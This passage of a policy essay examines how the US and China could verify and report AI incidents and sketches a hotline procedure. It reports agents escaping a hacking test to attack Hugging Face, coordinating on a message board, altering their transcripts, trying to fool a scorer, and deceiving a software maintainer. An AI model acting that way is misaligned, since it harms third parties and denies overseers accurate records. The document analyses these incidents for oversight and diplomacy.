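| Experiments on model behaviour | What a model tends to do, and when | The researchers, who can publish the whole set-up | Often, by repeating the experiment on its own models |
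| Expert forecasts | What informed people expect | Nobody | It can check the reasoning but not the prediction |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and off the public internet. Some of them got out through Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied them with software packages, and then attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

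OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task and joined anyway.

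OpenAI was slow to notice. It admits in its technical report that on 27 June an alarm led its staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages through Artifactory, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

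### What Beijing could confirm for itself

An official in Beijing who trusts neither OpenAI nor the US government could still establish that the attack took place. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) when it did not know which model the attackers were using and had no reason to blame OpenAI. It later recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. The company reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and matched them with its own records, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

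Hugging Face did much of this analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese specialists could therefore repeat the work with a Chinese model on their own computers if Hugging Face gave them the full logs. They would have to trust that an American company had not made the logs up, but a company has little to gain from inventing a failure of its own security.

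The agents' way out of the test environment, a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, is even easier to check. JFrog confirmed that it had repaired the flaw, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Customers run Artifactory on their own machines, so Chinese engineers could compare the versions from before and after the repair. JFrog also published its own account, which describes agents using leftover access to Artifactory as a shared memory. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre issued a public warning on 31 July, NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), but it lists OpenAI's announcement among its references, so it is not independent proof of what the agents did.

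It is harder to confirm that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face could see them submitting answers to a test, which suggests that a developer was running them, but the evidence that the developer was OpenAI is the company's own admission. Beijing might well accept that admission, because it embarrassed OpenAI and exposed the company to legal risk. The security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under American computer-crime law.

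A victim's records can show what the agents did, but the best evidence of why they did it is in files that only the developer holds. Hugging Face, working from the logs, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

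METR discloses that its access to those files was limited. Its team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the list of questions, and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. The investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions.

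The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, they made the record show a different command from the one they ran. METR found only small trials of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages in any important way. A rival government with no access to the originals would have less reason to be confident, and the problem will get worse as agents become better at hiding what they have done.

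Beijing could therefore confirm that a large automated attack took place, how the agents could have escaped and what they did at Hugging Face, but it couldn't confirm that the agents acted without human direction. This evidence is enough to justify isolating models better during tests, but not to prove that AI in general is becoming harder to control. American officials would have the same difficulty if a Chinese company's model did the same thing. Schneier wrote that such an incident would cause an international crisis. The company's assurance that it was only a test would then count for little without records from someone else.

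### Same facts, different lessons

Chinese readers had good access to the findings because OpenAI and METR both published Chinese translations. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, covered them in neutral, technical language, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo instead promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help.

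Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had "saved the day". One Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack quickly, but the company's statement of 16 July describes using it to analyse the logs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the OpenAI and METR reports closely, found no evidence that open models helped significantly while the attack was under way.

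Some Americans also drew a lesson that suited them. Hugging Face had turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked much of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, took this as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Hugging Face, however, had written that its experience was not an argument against such safeguards.

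Testing the models would be a better way to settle such disputes. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recommends comparing American and Chinese models on tests built from the experience of working security specialists, instead of assuming that a model is safe or dangerous based on its origin. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, wants incident reports to separate confirmed fact from speculation and from claims that still lack evidence. Both governments could adopt this rule even if they agreed on little else. Zhou told his followers that the separation matters more now because AI can produce technical analyses that look professional even when they are false.

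### Anthropic's three break-ins and a British test

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and got into the systems of real organizations. The testers had given Claude a fictional target, but mistakes in the set-up left real systems within its reach. PBS reports that the earliest case dates from April and that Claude used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look and notified the organizations three days later.

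This is weaker evidence for a rival than the Hugging Face case. Anthropic did not name the organizations, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Nobody outside Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular, has published an account of the break-ins from its own records. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, repeats Anthropic's disclosure and so is not a second source. An AI system wrote the summary, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

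The next case came from a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which it gave agents open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In one sequence, an agent tried to get the human maintainer of a software project to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. It found no evidence of harm.

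AISI's evidence is more credible than a company's because AISI does not sell AI models, although Beijing may discount findings from a close American ally. AISI may also have contributed to the result by not explicitly telling the agents what they must not do on the internet, which was one of five possible factors it identified, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A sceptic can fairly say that the test showed what happens when people give capable agents vague limits, as many ordinary users will.

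The British rate, 10 runs in 122, is not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, even though it is about 1,900 times higher. AISI deliberately put its agents online and counted any action outside the test's scope. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations in runs where internet access was possible but not intended. If Washington and Beijing exchange incident figures without first agreeing on what to count, each will be able to make the other's companies look reckless.

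Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The British case is a third, though all three incidents occurred in tests of hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They are good evidence that isolation fails and that agents will use the openings they find, but they do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

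### Tests of dangerous capability

Incidents are rare and messy, but a test can give every model the same problem. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to take over the network. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

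Chinese scientists cannot repeat that test because Anthropic gives them no access to the model, but they have run similar tests on models available to them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an assessment of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

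Those results are too old to describe today's models, but they show that a Chinese state-backed institute was looking for many of the same dangers as AISI and the American companies. That makes it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss such tests as an American invention. It also gives American officials evidence to consider besides speeches. Testing remains weak in both countries because a developer can still withhold its best model from outside testers.

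Governments can share testing methods more safely than models, because handing over a model gives away everything it can do. If the two governments agree on a method, each can run the tests at home and exchange a summary of the results. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes approaches to testing as one of the most valuable things the two countries could share, and mentions tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. He adds that a detailed description of tests also shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, while a promise to take it "very seriously" does not.

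Testing a model for a dangerous skill can also help it acquire that skill. If a developer runs a model on a set of hacking problems many times and rewards each success, the model can get better at hacking. A detailed biological test might also reveal which steps in making a pathogen are hardest. Sheehan accepts that testing for a capability can be close to building it, and he proposes weighing how much each exchange would improve safety against how much it would improve capability. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Where the details are too sensitive, the two sides could discuss their general approach and keep the test questions secret.

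Even a score alone gives some indication of who is ahead, and Armstrong and his colleagues found that this kind of knowledge could make a race more dangerous. The governments could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a model had passed an agreed level. They would still need some way to catch a false report.

### Experiments on behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, while behavioural experiments examine what it does in particular situations, such as when its task is impossible or nobody seems to be watching. Researchers can often run these experiments on open-weight models and publish everything needed to repeat them, so their results are the easiest kind of evidence for a rival to check.

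The best-known Chinese example shows why repeating an experiment is not enough. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

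Critics objected that the title claimed far more than the experiment showed. The models were following an instruction, and their own files were already on the machine, so the task came close to copying a folder and starting a program. They did not have to steal their files from a guarded server, find a computer to run on or hide from anyone trying to stop them. Another laboratory could reproduce the percentages exactly and still disagree about the danger. The useful part of the paper is its description of the set-up, which lets readers judge how far the experiment was from a real escape.

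The Hugging Face case suggests a better experiment. According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI also found that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and that the model behind most of the attack had trained during that period. These findings suggest that impossible tasks, long running times and a channel between agents encourage cheating. A Chinese laboratory could test that on Chinese models in a sealed environment, changing one condition at a time. If its agents also began to cheat together, Beijing would have evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's account.

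Finding the cause in OpenAI's own model would require much more access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone on to do something worse. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The August investigation covered neither question.

### Forecasts and the sceptics

Forecasts describe the worst outcomes, which nobody can observe in advance, and they are the easiest evidence to dismiss. In an essay for GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer called the argument that AI will destroy humanity "vague". When Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger, had to be specific, he suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. Bremmer considers these possible crises, but not the end of civilization. He adds that companies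 preparing to sell shares benefit from making their products sound all-powerful, and that a slower pace would suit them while they struggle to finance and build data centres.

His point about interests, like Karpf's doubts about Amodei, applies to executives' forecasts but much less to the summer's incidents. Those incidents are unlikely to have been publicity stunts, as Pinsent Masons reports some commentators wondered, because Hugging Face reported a crime to the authorities before anyone had named OpenAI, and a stunt would hardly have included weeks of missed warnings. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the break-in implied. His fiancé works at Anthropic, so he has a connection to declare too, which is another reason to argue from the logs.

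Bremmer expects both rogue AI and people misusing AI to cause crises, and he wants an independent international body, similar to a central bank, to deal with them. Someone who accepts his view of extinction could still support an incident channel and shared tests.

The Trump administration has acted on evidence that a particular model can do something dangerous, but not on general predictions. Trump has called warnings about AI a conspiracy and written that all AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President". Yet in June his administration used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks, according to Fortune. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol.

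Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told a discussion on Capitol Hill in the spring that there is still no scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He sees this as a reason not to build it yet, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. Bremmer and Trump instead want stronger evidence of danger before they accept talk of extinction. More incident reports will not fully settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how much risk to run while the evidence is incomplete.

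### Building a common account

Beijing also disputes who gets to define safety. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, complained that Americans label cheaper and more open Chinese models a safety threat when the models are really competitors. It called for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept", in ChinaTalk's translation. Bessent had taken nearly the opposite position in the spring, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. If both mean it, the two governments will need a description of the risks written by someone else.

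The closest thing to a shared assessment of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts review the published research, describe what it supports and say where specialists disagree. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate people to comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They make no policy recommendations, so a government can accept their account of the evidence without committing to a response.

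China is among the countries that back the report. The United States supported the first full edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026, according to Bengio. The second edition came out before Mythos and the summer's break-ins. The report relies on published evidence. The next edition can cover the Hugging Face incident well, because the victim, the software maker and outside investigators have all published accounts. It will have less evidence on Anthropic's three incidents unless the company or the organizations involved release more.

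## How a warning would pass between the two capitals

The two governments agreed on the incident channel in September but did not settle how it would work. On 10 November Bessent described a direct line through which each country could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan, and neither government has since announced that it is operating. A hypothetical case helps show what they still have to settle.

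Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an agent can attack a practice network, and a mistake in the set-up lets the agent reach the internet. At 9 a.m. Beijing time on a Monday, the agent logs in to a large Chinese hospital's network through an old account with a weak password. It copies some staff records and changes settings in the appointment system, so the doctors go back to paper. Nobody is hurt, and the laboratory's staff have not noticed the break-in.

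### Detection

The hospital will probably notice first, because its appointment system has stopped working. Its technicians can see log-ins from a rented server, perhaps in a third country, but they can't tell that an AI agent made them or which company runs it. Hugging Face was in the same position in July.

China already has fast reporting rules for the hospital's side of the incident. Since November 2025, operators of networks the state classes as critical have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident to their supervising authority and the police. Other operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. In the most serious cases, those authorities must alert the national government within another hour. Officials in Beijing could therefore know by Monday afternoon that someone using a foreign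 server had disrupted a hospital, and they might well suspect a foreign government.

The channel should let Chinese officials send questions as well as receive reports. As Bessent describes it, each country reports on its own models, so Chinese officials would be waiting to hear from Americans who do not know about the break-in. If they could send the time of the break-in and the server's address, American officials could ask the laboratories to search their records that day.

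Without such a question, the wait could be long. According to VOA, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, at least 44 days after it happened. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

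More than half of the delay therefore came before the incident was discovered. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. Regular searches of old test records might have shortened it, as Anthropic's quick discovery of its own break-ins suggests.

### From the laboratory to Washington

Suppose the laboratory finds the break-in on Wednesday and stops the agent. Whether it must tell anyone depends on which rules apply.

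| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
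| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of the affected network | Supervising authority and police, or the provincial CAC office | 1 hour for critical networks; 4 hours for most others |

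The Chinese reporting deadlines are in hours and the American ones are in days. The Chinese rules require the victim to report an incident, while the American and European rules require the developer to report it. The two systems could complement each other, but only if someone connects them. None of these rules requires a company to tell a foreign government that its AI agent has entered the computer systems of a hospital in that government's country.

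The Californian law might not apply. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody in the hospital was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but this agent only used an opening that its testers had left. If the laboratory did report the incident, California could pass the report to Washington but would not have to.

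US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI system, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a break-in at one Chinese hospital might not qualify. A bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model evading human oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. The bill has stalled, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

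The White House has tried to fill the gap by taking a more active role after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October. In one incident, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to coordinate AI policy, then told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

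It is unclear how binding that instruction is. Jay Clayton, who heads the force, said on 17 October that it was still considering mandatory reporting, and its recommendations are not due until about February. Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules. They add that the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September, sets no deadlines and does not require reports to regulators.

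VOA quotes Triolo, the industry analyst, as saying both countries would first need domestic systems that make their major AI companies report serious incidents. He is right that the channel will carry little without them. But Karson and Koh, of the American think tank IAPS, argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the two governments shouldn't wait to perfect their domestic systems, because they think the risks are growing too fast. The hospital case supports starting now, because a question from Beijing could prompt a search in America even if no American law required a report.

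### How serious is it?

American officials who hear from the laboratory on Wednesday must decide whether the break-in is serious enough to mention to China. The two governments have published no common scale for rating such incidents. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash.

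Three specialists gave VOA different answers. Triolo would start with an agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Karson and Koh would limit the term to a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

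| Proposed trigger | Does the hospital case qualify? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access by an agent | Yes, from the first log-in | It also covers trivial break-ins |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Perhaps, if the hospital has to turn patients away | The warning may come after the harm |
| Sisson: accident or deliberate attack | Yes, as an accident, once officials know the cause | Nobody may know the cause at first |
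| Karson and Koh: danger requiring a large-scale response | Probably not | It omits small break-ins that a rival could misread |

Triolo's trigger, unauthorized access, is the best one for a first notice because a technician can confirm it from the records without estimating harm or guessing at motives. It also covers the incidents most likely to cause a quarrel. When American officials proposed the channel in September, one suggested use was to tell the other side about an autonomous system's action that could be mistaken for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. A small break-in at a hospital or power company could be mistaken for an attack even if it did no damage.

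On present numbers, trivial notices do not seem likely to overwhelm officials. Anthropic's search of its records and the British tests each found at most ten runs that might have called for a notice. If agents become much more common, the governments could send minor cases in a weekly list.

Chan's and Sisson's proposals are more useful for deciding how fast to send a message and who should read it. Actual harm to patients could justify an immediate call between duty officers. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. The hospital case begins as a written notice between specialists and escalates only if patients are in danger or the agent has not been contained.

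### The decision to notify

No American office is clearly responsible for approving a warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute, including Commerce, State, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, but finds that none is clearly in charge of testing models or of diplomacy with China on reducing risks. In China, at least eight bodies share the work, among them the CAC, the Foreign Ministry, the security services and the armed forces. If officials have to consult all of them, approving a message could take longer than finding the break-in did.

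Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with technical help from the Commerce Department's testing centre. State already runs the American end of a link for exchanging notices about nuclear risks, so it has staff who know the work. They suggest that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) run the Chinese end together, or that the CAC take the lead. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a political dispute.

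Current appointments do not follow that design. Bessent's Treasury leads the dialogue, while Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is building the domestic reporting process. An intelligence chief is a poor choice to run the channel. Chinese officials would wonder what his agencies had added to a notice or removed from it, and American intelligence officers would have their own reasons to delay one. He could still collect the companies' reports if a civilian office with its own technical staff decided what to send to China.

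The testing centre may also be too small for the task. Lee and Hedlin write that its annual budget is $15 million and its British counterpart's is almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers only one. Beijing has a different problem, they write in a longer version of their article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, because many of China's best specialists work in private institutes with no power to inspect a company's internal logs.

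Even a well-staffed office would be tempted to wait until it knew exactly what had happened. In their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or other "unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, neither side could justify a delay by saying it was still investigating. An AI agreement could use the same rule, so that Washington would report the hospital break-in on Wednesday and explain it later.

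### What the message should contain

Diplomats should agree on the form of a notice before anyone needs to send one, because an official who has a list to fill in spends less time deciding how much to admit. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The international convention on early notification, adopted that September, lists what a government must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident, its likely cause and the measures taken. Both the United States and China have joined it.

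In the hospital case, the first message could be this short:

> At 01:00 UTC on Monday an AI agent being tested in the United States entered a hospital network in your country without authorization. We stopped the agent at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. It used the attached server addresses and one staff account. It copied staff records and changed the appointment system. We do not yet know whether it left any programs behind. An engineer can answer questions at this number.

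The hospital could act on this at once by closing the account, blocking the addresses and searching for leftover programs. The Americans admit in the message what they do not know, which makes a later correction less suspicious. Karson and Koh suggest saving time on definitions by building a standard form from existing work, such as the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the public AI Incident Database.

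The sample message also partly answers the objection that a notice exposes secrets. It leaves out the model's name, training, instructions and test scores, because the hospital needs none of them to repair its network. It still reveals that an American agent can break into a hospital through a weak password, but the hospital could learn most of that from its own records.

A previously unknown software flaw would be harder to handle, because a government that received the details could use the flaw against others before the maker repaired it. Washington could tell the maker first, send Beijing only the steps that protect the hospital, and give the full explanation after the repair. This would delay some information, but much less than withholding the whole notice would. Triolo told VOA that how well the two sides protect sensitive information would determine how long the channel lasts. Each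 government should therefore limit who can read a notice and promise not to publish it without the sender's consent.

The message then needs a fast route. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) reports that before 1963, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent telegrams to a messenger. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled praying that the young man would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl". Messages travelled too slowly during the Cuban missile crisis, so the American and Soviet governments set up the Moscow hotline. Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, but Karson and Koh write that a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. An AI agent could do a great deal in that time, so the AI channel needs staff on duty at both ends day and night.

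### Will Beijing answer?

China has a poor record of answering American calls in a crisis. It did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh add that China left the defence link unused during the dispute over its balloon in 2023. Ruhl describes a more encouraging case from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack and reportedly used the defence link to reassure it.

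In the 2001 and 2023 crises, each government blamed the other, so Beijing could show displeasure by refusing a call. The hospital notice gives Chinese officials something they want, and because it is in writing, they can use it without replying. Automatic confirmation of receipt would at least let Washington know that the message had arrived. Daily test messages would also help, because duty officers used to exchanging them would find it harder to ignore a real warning without a deliberate order. Karson and Koh recommend regular use for the same reason. The two governments currently have no habit of official contact on AI to build on. In September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

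A government that receives a notice may not believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A spy agency could break into the hospital and then use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a notice could achieve. Suppose that Chinese officials first think there is a 30% chance that the break-in was deliberate. They also think that Washington would send a prompt notice after 80% of real accidents, but would send a false one after only 20% of deliberate attacks. When the notice arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

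(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

If they think an attacker would send a false notice as often as an honest government would send a true one, the figure stays at 30%. A notice is persuasive only to the extent that lying in one is risky. Checkable details make lying riskier because the hospital can compare the times, addresses and changed settings with its own records, and an invented story is more likely to contain a mistake. Later access to the laboratory's records would make lying riskier still.

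Having the channel also has a drawback. Using the same numbers, if no notice arrives, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack rises from 30% to about 63%, because Chinese officials expect an honest government to have written by now. If OpenAI's 84-day delay had involved a Chinese portal, Beijing could have read the silence as a sign of guilt when Washington did not know about the incident. Each government should therefore tell the other how quickly its companies usually find and report incidents, and shorten that time before the other comes to rely on prompt notices.

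A notice should also never oblige the hospital or the Chinese government to hold back in defending the network. They could still block the agent, investigate and protest as they would have without a notice, so an attacker would gain little protection by sending one. Karson and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel. That works when both sides recognize an attack as deliberate, but doubtful cases belong in the channel, because a government that is still unsure has the most use for an explanation. If supposed American accidents kept hitting the same kind of Chinese target, Beijing would have good reason to stop accepting that explanation.

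### Exchanging the findings

By the following week, the laboratory may know why the agent left its test network, and the hospital may have found files that the laboratory missed, so each could have evidence the other needs. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said that the force had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. The same instruction could apply when the victim is Chinese, but American officials would have to decide in advance what an American engineer may share with a Chinese hospital.

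The discussion that follows a warning could be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, under which American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They could discuss a near-collision as sailors, without first settling which country was in the right. The United States and China have a similar maritime arrangement, and Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting it for AI. The proposed body would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set the procedures for notices and review incidents afterwards. Its working groups would include technical officials and people from industry, which would help here because the engineers who can explain the agent's behaviour work for the laboratory.

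In the hospital case, a useful review would establish how the agent got online, why nobody noticed until Wednesday and whether the first message was accurate. Both governments could then change the form or the trigger if either had failed. The review need not decide on compensation or punishment, and if it did, lawyers would advise the laboratory to say as little as possible.

Before the channel opens, the two governments could practise on a case that is already public, such as the Medicare breach, by working out when each message should have been sent and what it should have contained. Specialists told VOA that even a first exchange of information about recent incidents would show that both sides were serious about keeping the channel open.

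## Limits on military use of AI

Limits on what armed forces let AI do could prevent some accidents that an incident channel could only help with afterward. Military use is the only area in which American and Chinese leaders have stated a limit on AI. In 2024 they stated one in writing for nuclear weapons. In 2026, according to the American account, they stated another for "major military actions", but only in conversation.

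### The leaders' words

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in a November 2024 statement quoted by Sullivan.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the 2026 understanding. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times reports that he said later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

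These versions set different limits. Taken literally, "any military decisions" covers everything from a missile strike to a program that schedules supply trucks. "Major military actions" would let machines decide on smaller strikes. The version about launching an operation covers only its start, so machines could pick every target once a general has given the order. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so his words shouldn't be read as strictly as a treaty, but there is no written version to check them against. Trump told reporters only that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the limit would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

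The Chinese readout is broader but weaker. Xi's call to "ensure that AI remains under human control", quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), covers civilian as well as military AI. But it is something Xi urged rather than something the two men agreed on, and it does not mention weapons or military decisions. The published text would allow a Chinese official either to treat Bessent's account as an application of Xi's sentence or to deny that Beijing ever accepted a military limit.

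### Four limits, not one

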